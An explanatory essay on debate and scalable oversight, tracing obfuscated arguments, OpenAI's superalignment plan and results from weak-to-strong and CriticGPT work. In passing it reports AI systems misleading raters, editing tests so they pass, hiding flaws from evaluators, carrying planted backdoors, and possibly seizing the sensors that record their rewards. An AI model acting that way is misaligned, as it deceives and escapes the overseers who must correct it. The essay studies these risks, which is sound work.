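# The place of debate and amplified oversight in the alignment plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

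## Debate, amplified oversight and flaws that nobody can locate

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and each earns reward for exposing flaws in the other's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for methods of supervising AI systems that still work when the systems are more capable than their supervisors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published documents on how they hope to supervise such systems, and all three discuss debate or a closely related method.

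### When people can no longer judge

Much of current training relies on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. This approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states explicitly. For example, people can see whether a robot has landed a backflip even if they couldn't program it to do one.

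Training on human ratings fails once raters cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. They then rate a wrong answer that looks right as highly as a correct one, so training teaches the model to produce answers that look right, whether or not they are.

It is easy to show that people misjudge AI answers. In *Human-AI Interaction (2026)*, an experiment with problems about digital circuits, students marked a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgments on seven questions, and a plausible explanation seemed to persuade them. It is harder to establish whether RLHF makes this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness, and that evaluators approved far more wrong answers afterwards. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans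 via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, corrected one of the experiments and could not reproduce the effect.

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. There is also good evidence of the same mechanism when the flawed judge is a program. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured coding environments, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. The incentive is real, but it is uncertain how strongly it acts through human raters.

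### One debate, step by step

In a debate, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. The debaters can be two copies of one model, so that they are evenly matched, and training reinforces the moves that win. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate each time.

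*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice, an AI system, has written a large change to a program and claims that it is correct. Bob, a second AI system, disagrees and claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input and arrives at the right value. Bob disputes one line of the trace, a call to a software library, saying that the library does not behave as Alice describes. She cites the documentation, and he replies that the version running in production differs from the documented one.

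The judge then looks up the version. If Bob is right about it, he wins the debate and the reward, and Alice takes the corresponding loss. If he is wrong, the reverse happens. The judge has not read the rest of the change and does not need to understand it.

Settling a large question on a version number is justified because Bob could have attacked anything, and a strong Bob attacks where Alice is weakest. The possible claims, objections and replies form a tree far too large to show anyone, but a debate follows a single path from the root to one tip. If both players choose their moves well, the result at that tip is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet a novice can count the score at the end of a game between experts.

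Their example of counting prime numbers shows exactly how much work debate saves the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,600 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks, and after at most 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge, who until then has only added and subtracted, tests whether that number is prime.

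The general result uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In this result, the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system proposes an answer x to a question q and the judge checks it, the problems they can solve have the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which is the class NP. Adding an opponent's reply y gives "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which means Alice has a statement that no reply can defeat. When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

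Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer, the judge needs to read only about log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the value at every gate. The other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate.

Both theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Whether debate works for real models depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim is true, they hope the debaters will settle into an equilibrium in which each does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Otherwise, the same training could produce models that are skilled at lying.

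"AI safety via debate" treats the claim as something to test in each setting. Its own test was modest, a game about images of handwritten digits with a program as judge. The paper also warns that judges may cling to what they already believe, and that training might go in circles, with honest debaters forgetting how to catch lies until lying works again. Even if debate works, the paper says, other methods will probably be needed alongside it, because it was not designed to keep a system's behavior reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

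### Other ways to amplify a judge

Google DeepMind calls this line of work amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company's account of its safety research, defines the goal as human feedback on a superhuman system's output that is as good as the feedback a human would give if they understood all the system's reasons for the output and had unlimited time to reflect. Debate is its main example, and several related methods share the goal.

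In critique, a model points out mistakes in an output, and a person rates the output after reading the criticism. The criticism may itself be wrong, so one might want a criticism of the criticism, and repeating this leads to debate.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which starts by training AI assistants on tasks that people can judge. The assistants help people evaluate a harder task, those evaluations train the next assistants, and the process repeats.

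*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers them, the person combines the answers, and the model trains on the combined answer before the next round.

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, and they expected the two to be similarly powerful in theory. In practice, basic amplification relies on a person to find flaws by asking good sub-questions, while debate rewards an opponent for finding them, which is an advantage only if the opponent is able to find them.

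### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Barnes and Christiano had found several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, and had changed the rules to block them. These changes did not stop one tactic, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone, including the debater, to locate.

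In a simplified case, Alice defends a false conclusion by splitting it into q = 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to stand. One is false, but neither Alice nor her honest opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob has independent grounds for knowing that the conclusion is wrong, so he knows that there is a false sub-claim, and the rules require him to name one for the judge to examine. He can only guess, and his chance of being right is 1 in 100, or 1 in q in general. The other 99 times, the judge examines a true sub-claim and declares Alice the winner, so training on those verdicts rewards her for defending a false conclusion.

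A patient judge could check all 100 sub-claims, but in a serious debate each one is too big to check directly, and Alice splits whichever one Bob picks into 100 more. If she hides the error equally well at each level, his chance of reaching it falls to 1 in 10,000 after two levels and 1 in a million after three. The debate also loses the saving from following a single path. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, gives a two-level example. With 100 steps at each level, Alice would normally write out 200 steps instead of 10,000. If she can hide an error that neither side can find, she has to write out all 10,000.

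Letting Bob win by saying that some step must be wrong, even if he cannot tell which, does not help. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. The judge could not tell these cases apart, because in both one debater vouches for a long argument, the other doubts it, and every step that anyone checks looks fine.

The problem arises when an argument is both long and fragile. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 30 of the 100 sub-claims were false, then checking ten at random would find a false one in more than 97% of the cases where the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought debate could still verify arguments that are short or can survive a few errors, and debate protocols designed since 2025 build on the same observation. But Barnes and Christiano also believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

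A debater needs no special insight to build an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest person would say, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. Questioning the debater about the error reveals little, because the debater does not know where it is.

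RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. If Alice claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, Bob knows that at least one half of her claim is false, but he cannot reliably say which half unless he can factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that his own proof is much easier to check than Alice's. The physics arguments bothered them more because, as far as they could tell, for every physics question they had been studying they could build a dishonest argument that passed for honest.

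The finding is strong, but the experiment was limited. The questions came from one subject, and the researchers had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaw. Theorists have still taken the finding seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might use evidence to argue that a debate-trained system is safe, names obfuscated arguments as the main way debate's central step can fail. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, since it can split a question into sub-questions that the model cannot answer, and the results look the same as they would if the model could answer them.

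### Flaws the judge cannot follow, and knowledge without words

A flaw that nobody can locate is a different problem from a flaw that one debater has found but the judge cannot understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, with its first mistake on page 1729. A debater who knows the page can explain the mistake by breaking the step down until the judge can check an inference by its form, without knowing what the terms mean. Whether people can do this reliably is an open question. Better judges or clearer rules might help them, but would not help a debater who doesn't know which page the mistake is on.

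A model may also be unable to put the basis for its answer into words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that a model's reasons may rest on statistical patterns in a large dataset, or on concepts with no short description in ordinary language. The answer may then have no flaw, but its defender still has nothing to show the judge. Barnes and Christiano thought that debate suits answers a model reaches through step-by-step reasoning, and probably does poorly with those it reaches by generalizing from examples. Bob can have the same difficulty with an obfuscated argument. He may be confident that the conclusion is wrong because of long experience with similar problems, but that experience doesn't help him locate Alice's error.

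### What to ask of a company's plan

How much these limits matter depends on how a company uses debate and what else it relies on. Debate might supply a training signal, serve as a check on a finished model, or provide most of the argument that the model is safe. A weakness that is tolerable in a check could invalidate a safety argument that rests mainly on debate. Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and monitoring (checking its outputs or internal activity during use) might catch what a judge missed, provided that they do not fail in the same cases. A plan should explain how the company would find out that debate had failed and what would happen then. It should also address the case where both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

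## OpenAI's 2022–2023 plan to align an automated alignment researcher

Debate began at OpenAI but played only a small part in the alignment plan the company published four years later. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu mentioned debate once, alongside iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, and said OpenAI was mainly building on the last of these. Leike, who led the company's alignment work, defended the plan that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The following July, he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a larger version of the plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

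### A smaller goal than solving alignment

OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working no matter how capable AI became, and it expected such a method to be very hard to find. It aimed instead to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to align that system well enough that people could hand it most of the work. The system would then help align its successors. By 2023 OpenAI was calling this system an automated alignment researcher.

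The first of the 2022 plan's three parts was RLHF, which OpenAI already used on the models it sold. People preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those of a pretrained model 100 times larger, and the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough for much more capable systems.

The second part was to train models that help people judge. One model wrote chapter summaries so that people could evaluate a summary of a book they hadn't read. Another searched the web and supplied quotes and links for checking facts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries. People who saw its criticisms found 50% more flaws on average, and the criticisms also helped with summaries that other people had written to be plausible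 but wrong. Leike was surprised that a model with no superhuman abilities could help so much on a task that people do not find hard. He suspected that the raters might not have been very careful.

The third part was to have AI systems do the research itself, while people spent more and more of their time reviewing it.

Recursive reward modeling was supposed to make that review possible. In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described RLHF as its simplest case, in which a person judges an AI system's work without an assistant. In the next case, a second model assists, for example by pointing out a bug in code, which the person can confirm far more easily than find. Helping to evaluate a task should be easier than doing it, so the assistant should be easier to align than the system it helps supervise.

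OpenAI had little experience with oversight methods closer to debate than critique is. Leike wrote in 2023 that language models had not been good enough to do much beyond write critiques, though his team had tried a little with early versions of GPT-4. He told Filan that the team wanted to try every oversight technique and compare them, whereas other companies had bet on particular ones.

Leike thought recursive reward modeling had to scale only far enough for people to supervise a large amount of alignment research, and he did not expect it to scale indefinitely. He thought this would be easier because the automated researcher would not need internet access, persistent memory, goals of its own, or knowledge of biology and most other subjects. It also would not have to report every flaw it could detect in a proposal, as long as people had some other way to find the rest.

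This goal might still be too ambitious. OpenAI acknowledged that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without better alignment. Filan told Leike that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan toward goals and think well about how AI systems go wrong, and that this combination sounds dangerous in itself. Leike replied that people could give the system small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and reward each answer without waiting years to see how the research turned out. Filan saw a tension between these small tasks and the hope of automating 99.9% of the work, because much of that work is deciding what is worth doing.

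*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 essay in which Leike conceded that a system very similar to his automated alignment researcher might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. His main answer was that other people would automate machine learning research anyway. He also expected alignment to gain more from automation, because far fewer people were working on it. His main answer is hardly a reason for optimism, since it means that the alignment researcher would arrive together with systems that make alignment more urgent.

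### Is checking research easier than doing it?

The plan depended on a principle that Leike stated as "evaluation is easier than generation". If people can check alignment research with much less effort than it takes to produce, they can supervise a system that produces far more of it than they could themselves.

Leike's clearest examples came from computer science, where most researchers believe that the class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. He also gave everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, and buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers judge their staff in much less time than the staff spend working. Leike gave counterexamples too. Buyers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement works, and the market is full of bad ones. It is easier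 to write your own signature than to decide whether a squiggle is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognize the encrypted data as a picture of a dog.

The example closest to alignment research was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once had separate committees judge the same papers. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the highest-rated papers 94% of the time. The people OpenAI paid to compare model outputs agreed with each other about 70–80% of the time.

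In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the 77% figure "pretty terrible". Whenever two committees disagree, one of them is wrong, so if they disagreed on 23% of papers, at least 11.5% of their decisions were wrong. Mowshowitz put the share at one in eight or more. Some of the agreement would also have been chance, because committees reject most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time.

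Mowshowitz also objected to the comparison of hours. Painting a house might take 20 hours and judging the color 20 seconds, but most of those 20 hours did not go into choosing the color. Much of the time spent on a paper goes into running experiments and writing up, so it is little evidence of whether good ideas are harder to have than to recognize. The NeurIPS figures show that reviewers detect something real in a few hours, but not that they detect what matters most for safety, since two committees can agree and both be wrong.

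Leike did not claim his examples proved that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but he pointed out that if it weren't, human researchers would have trouble too. Someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else that the solution worked, and every AI developer would have to find its own.

He also described two situations in which the principle might fail. One is when the author of the work is trying to fool the evaluator. Programs that play Go better than any human turned out to have simple weaknesses that an opponent could exploit, and an evaluator may have similar weaknesses. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers in the model. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the training code.

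In the other situation, the evaluator can't try out the work. Running a program is usually the quickest way to find out what it does, but if the program might attack the computer it runs on, someone has to review it first. Leike thought it might then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property.

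Both situations are central to supervising an AI system that nobody yet trusts. Mowshowitz argued that even if evaluation is easy 90% or 99% of the time, a deceptive system would do its damage in the remaining cases. The average ease of evaluating ordinary tasks therefore gives little assurance about a system that can choose where to hide a flaw.

### Work that fools its reviewers

Critics had already raised a more general version of this objection in the forum discussion of an earlier essay by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). They argued that training on reviewers' approval rewards alignment proposals that fool reviewers as much as it rewards sound ones, and that searching harder for proposals that win approval turns up more flawed ones that reviewers can't tell apart from good work.

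One commenter put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of these would work. A text picked at random from the promising ones then has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working. Choosing the most impressive text doesn't improve the odds, because the reviewer's impressions give no further information about which texts work. Something other than the reviewer's impressions therefore has to steer the system toward proposals that work.

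Another commenter replied that the same count would give an equally discouraging result for human researchers, whose proposals also have to look good to their colleagues. The result is also the same however good the reviewer is, which suggests that the count leaves out something important. This commenter thought that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work in a short review, but that good work soon becomes the easier way to succeed in a long review where well-informed critics point out holes. The original critic answered that people can inspect their own thinking and explain it to others, while an AI system that thinks very differently might find it easier to fake reasoning that people can follow than to actually reason that way.

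Leike's reply distinguished a strong claim from a weaker one. The strong claim is that people without AI assistance can reject every bad proposal, even if they also reject some good ones. If that were true, ordinary RLHF would be enough to supervise an automated alignment researcher. Leike thought it was probably false, though he wasn't sure it would be false for the first systems able to do useful research. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

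In the same discussion, one commenter responded to Leike's worry about convincing other developers by suggesting that people might be far too easy to convince, because they tend to accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. The commenter's example was cryptography, where researchers spent much longer learning to recognize a secure cipher than designing AES, a widely used one, and still have no proof that AES is secure. The commenter guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort. Others replied that a good cipher is still easier to recognize than to invent. That may be true in an established field, but alignment research in 2022 had no comparable body of known attacks for testing proposals.

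Leike's reply also moves the problem to the assistant, which may learn to write convincing criticisms instead of correct ones if people train it by rewarding criticisms they find convincing. Filan raised the concern that training might produce assistants that write what he called pseudo-critiques, and that people working with them would get better at spotting things that only sound like problems. Leike called the concern valid and said it was one of the main things his team had to find out by experiment. For instance, the team could deliberately train a deceptive model and see how much effort it took to get it past the assistants.

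### What a model leaves unsaid

Saunders and colleagues could test part of this by measuring what they called the discriminator-critique gap, which compares how well a model can detect flaws with how often it mentions them. Leike explained to Filan how it works.

First, a person or a model makes a second version of a response to a task, adding a subtle flaw. Leike preferred to use a model because the flaws would then be more like those that AI systems really introduce. Next, the researchers train a model as a discriminator to tell flawed versions from originals, and measure its accuracy. They then ask the model to critique the flawed version, check whether the critique mentions the flaw, and calculate a second accuracy figure from the critiques. The gap is the difference between the two figures. If a model picked out the flawed version 90% of the time, but its critiques supported the right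 choice only 65% of the time, the gap would be 25 percentage points.

A large gap would mean that the model can detect many problems it doesn't point out. A small gap would be reassuring even about sabotage, since a second copy of a model should be able to recognize malicious code that the first copy hid in a program, and the small gap suggests it would tell people.

The test assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model can detect. Leike thought this was reasonable because training can adjust every part of the network at once. If a single neuron among a billion indicated whether code was bad, about 30 examples would in principle be enough to find it, since each example can rule out half the remaining candidates. He added that real networks do not store knowledge so neatly.

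Leike reported that the gap in the 2022 experiments was surprisingly small. His team then looked for a clear case of a large gap in toy tasks and in coding problems built for the purpose, but found none. He took this as a sign that the models of the time were quite good at reporting flaws in their own work. But the gap did not shrink as models got larger, which worried him.

Filan pointed out that if people label the examples, the discriminator may learn only which responses look flawed to people, rather than which really are flawed. Leike answered that the team could check the reason a planted flaw makes a response worse, which is much easier than finding the flaw, but he conceded that they still would not know the right answer for certain. An advantage over asking human experts is that the method can work on tasks where the experts disagree, which are common in alignment research.

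### Throwing out work that nobody can verify

The discriminator-critique gap was also part of Leike's answer to obfuscated arguments. In his version of the problem, a debater falsely claims that a number is prime. The opponent may know from a statistical test that the number isn't prime, but can refute the claim in a debate only by finding a divisor.

Leike's first answer was that recursive reward modeling can handle this case. An assistant can explain to a person how the statistical test works, and the person can accept the result as sufficient evidence without the assistant having to identify a false step. This answers the example well, but it does not cover Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments, where the honest debater had no such test to show the judge.

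Leike then considered a harder case, in which a model has a reliable "intuition" that it can't explain or support. Suppose a model writes a program that works only if some number N is prime, but it can offer no evidence that N is prime. The assistant points out the missing evidence, and the people in charge reject the program. They don't need to know whether the model's intuition was right or the model was trying to slip in a bug, because they reject the program either way.

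Applied to obfuscated arguments, this rule means that people would reject long, fragile arguments whether or not they were sound. They would avoid acting on false arguments but lose the sound ones, a loss that debate was supposed to prevent. The rule is hard to apply because an obfuscated argument does not look like missing evidence, yet a reviewer has to treat it as no evidence at all, however convincing it seems.

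The discarded work is part of what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra resources or lost performance that come from requiring a system to be safe. The program that relied on N being prime might have been much faster than any program people could verify. For some tasks the model's help would be useless, and people would have to do the work themselves.

Such a tax would be hard to accept in many fields. Leike discussed a scenario in which an AI system predicts the effects of drugs in the body very accurately but can't explain its predictions. The system could design a valuable new drug, but no assistant could help people check that the drug was safe, and human trials would miss a side effect that took many years to appear. A company that refused to use the system would give up such drugs.

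Leike thought that alignment research could tolerate a much larger alignment tax, because the automated researcher would not have to compete for customers. A chatbot that is safer but noticeably less capable will lose users to its rivals. An automated researcher only has to be useful to the people who run it. Leike told Filan that the only real alternative was to hire more human researchers, which doesn't scale well. If the system is cheap enough to run in many copies, its owners can discard most of its output and still benefit.

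That holds only if enough of the important work can be verified. Throwing out nine results in ten is wasteful but workable if the tenth is as good as the rest. It defeats the purpose if nobody can check the results that would solve the problem. Alignment may well involve the kind of decisions that worried Barnes and Christiano, with no short or robust argument to support them. A large tax would also slow alignment work, which a reader of Leike's essay already worried would lag behind the growth of AI capabilities.

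Leike didn't know how often the problem would arise. If models often had reliable intuitions that they couldn't put into words, he expected the discriminator-critique gap to reveal at least some of them, since a discriminator can mark a response as flawed without saying why. The gap could therefore show when a model detects that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake, though it wouldn't reveal errors that the model doesn't detect at all, because the discriminator and the critique would both miss them.

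### More layers in 2023

OpenAI acknowledged that its 2022 plan put too little weight on interpretability and robustness (reliable behavior under unusual or hostile conditions), and that it was investing too little in both. Its July 2023 plan included both. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

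The new plan had three steps. The first was to develop a training method, for which OpenAI named two components. One was scalable oversight, though OpenAI did not commit to debate or any other technique. The other was generalization, the study of how a model trained on tasks people can supervise behaves on tasks they can't.

This second ingredient was a change of direction for Leike. In December 2022 he had wanted to avoid relying on generalization, because people who stop evaluating a system's work have no way to know when it goes wrong. He proposed giving every piece of work some chance of being checked. By July 2023 he thought generalization might be usable if researchers understood it. A group led by Collin Burns was splitting datasets into easy problems, which a small model got right, and harder ones, and was looking for ways to make a large model do well on both. This work led to the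 weak-to-strong experiments OpenAI later published.

The second step was to validate the trained model. OpenAI planned to automate the search for problematic behavior and for problematic patterns inside the network. Leike told Filan that his team would not train on the validation tests. A model trained on a test may learn only to pass it, and researchers could then no longer use the test to distinguish an honest model from one that is pretending. Leike thought that alignment might be solvable without interpretability and that interpretability alone would not solve it, but that any real insight into how a model works could help.

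He also suggested building two models, one trained with scalable oversight and checked using generalization, and the other trained with generalization and checked using scalable oversight. If the models disagreed about whether some code contained a hidden flaw, people would know to examine that code. This could help catch a flaw that one method misses, provided the other doesn't miss it for the same reason.

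In the third step, OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment. To keep this safe, Leike wanted to give the models harmless secret goals, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. The aim was to learn how hard it is to train a model that lies consistently and passes every check.

Mowshowitz was skeptical of these layers. He expected the tests to catch the kinds of misalignment researchers had thought of and to miss the others. If developers corrected what the tests caught, they would be selecting for problems the tests don't detect. Leike's decision to keep validation out of training reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a company that rejects one model after a failed test and trains another is still selecting for models that pass. Mowshowitz also compared a series of AI systems, each aligning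 the next, to a game of telephone in which errors build up.

Neither version of the plan treated debate as a guarantee of safety. In 2022, debate was one possible source of a training signal, and the plan had little else to catch mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI treated it as one candidate method for scalable oversight and intended to check the results by other means.

### How far would oversight scale?

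Soon after the July announcement, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked, in a forum discussion that Mowshowitz reprinted, whether the problem of obfuscated arguments had made researchers less optimistic about debate and iterated amplification. Dai had the impression that interest in both had waned since Barnes and Christiano described the problem.

Leike replied that he didn't understand why so many people had changed their minds because of it. He thought there had never been a good reason to believe that debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling would scale indefinitely. He also doubted that obfuscated arguments would be a big obstacle "for a while" in alignment research, the work he cared about most. He expected to rely heavily on scalable oversight to align a roughly human-level researcher, with generalization, interpretability and adversarial testing as other core parts.

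Paul Christiano, who had since left OpenAI, also answered. He thought neither debate nor amplification was likely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. But he had so far seen little sign that obfuscated arguments were a practical problem for aligning systems modestly more capable than people. He and Leike therefore agreed about the near term and agreed that the existing methods had a limit. But Christiano was looking for the missing ideas himself, while Leike hoped to build a system that would find them before the limit mattered.

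Neither of them had direct evidence about systems more capable than people, because no such systems existed. Christiano said that debate research had mostly run into more mundane difficulties, so the lack of practical trouble from obfuscated arguments may be partly due to how little people had tested.

Christiano also disagreed with Leike about how to evaluate an AI system's actions, though he wasn't sure of Leike's full position. He understood Leike to favor letting systems carry out experiments and then judging the results, much as a manager judges an employee. Christiano preferred to judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out, because a system rewarded for results might earn the highest reward by seizing control of the sensors or computers that record them.

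When supervisors judge proposals on paper, they may turn down some of an AI system's best ideas because the system has learned things about the consequences of an action that they don't know. This is another form of the alignment tax that Leike thought research could tolerate. Christiano thought a large tax was also a sign of danger, because a model that has learned things about the world that its supervisors don't know is better placed to deceive them. He did not think either problem was serious in 2023, but he expected the risk of takeover to become large eventually, and the tax from judging on paper could grow quickly as AI improved.

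## OpenAI's oversight work and safety plans after 2023

The first major result came from the study of generalization, which OpenAI had added to its plan in 2023. In December of that year, five months after OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, the team published an experiment on whether a model can learn to do better than its supervisor. Papers on critic models and on easily checked solutions followed in mid-2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

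### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a model far more capable than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers to set a ceiling for its performance.

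Flawed labels might only teach the student to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better than that, because a model that can write complicated code should already have some idea whether the code does what the user asked. The student would then need the labels only to learn which task to do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

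PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gets 75% has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between them, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. When Burns and colleagues trained the student to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, it recovered nearly 80%.

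On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller than they were, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped with chess but only a little with the language questions.

The last task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF. Students usually recovered about 10% of this gap and almost never more than 20%, and the chain of models did not help. This task is the closest of the three to real alignment training, so the poor result counts for more than the good ones. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

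Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong generalization trains a model on flawed verdicts in the hope that the model's own will be better. It involves no opponent, and nobody has to find the false step in an argument, but it may not avoid the problem of obfuscated arguments. Approving whatever looks right is a systematic error that is easy to learn, and Burns and colleagues warned that a student model may well pick up such errors.

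It would also be hard to know whether the method had worked, because calculating the PGR requires correct answers, which people won't have for research they can't evaluate. Burns and colleagues noted two other reasons their experiment may have been too easy. The large models had seen plenty of human-level work during pretraining, which may have made that knowledge easier to bring out than superhuman knowledge would be. Future models may also be much better at imitating people than these models were at imitating smaller ones.

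### Critics that look for bugs

The team's work on scalable oversight stayed closer to debate. OpenAI's critic models from 2022 had commented on summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and explains what is wrong with each.

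To make training data, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors, who already knew what was wrong with the altered code, then compared several critiques of it. OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write the kind of critique the contractors rated highly.

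CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers, drawn from the contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters who did not know who wrote each critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself.

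McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% did similarly badly. CriticGPT therefore found real flaws that people had missed, though most of its reports did not substantially lower the rating.

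Some of the bugs CriticGPT reported were imaginary, which was part of Filan's worry about pseudo-critiques. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's own. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews lead to a better model, because repeating all of RLHF with and without critics would have been too expensive.

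Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests than those trained with planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspected that this was because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to compare it with. The training therefore worked best when somebody already knew where the flaw was. CriticGPT's success with the "flawless" answers suggests that its skill carries over to flaws nobody planted, but a contractor could still recognize those flaws once a critique pointed them out.

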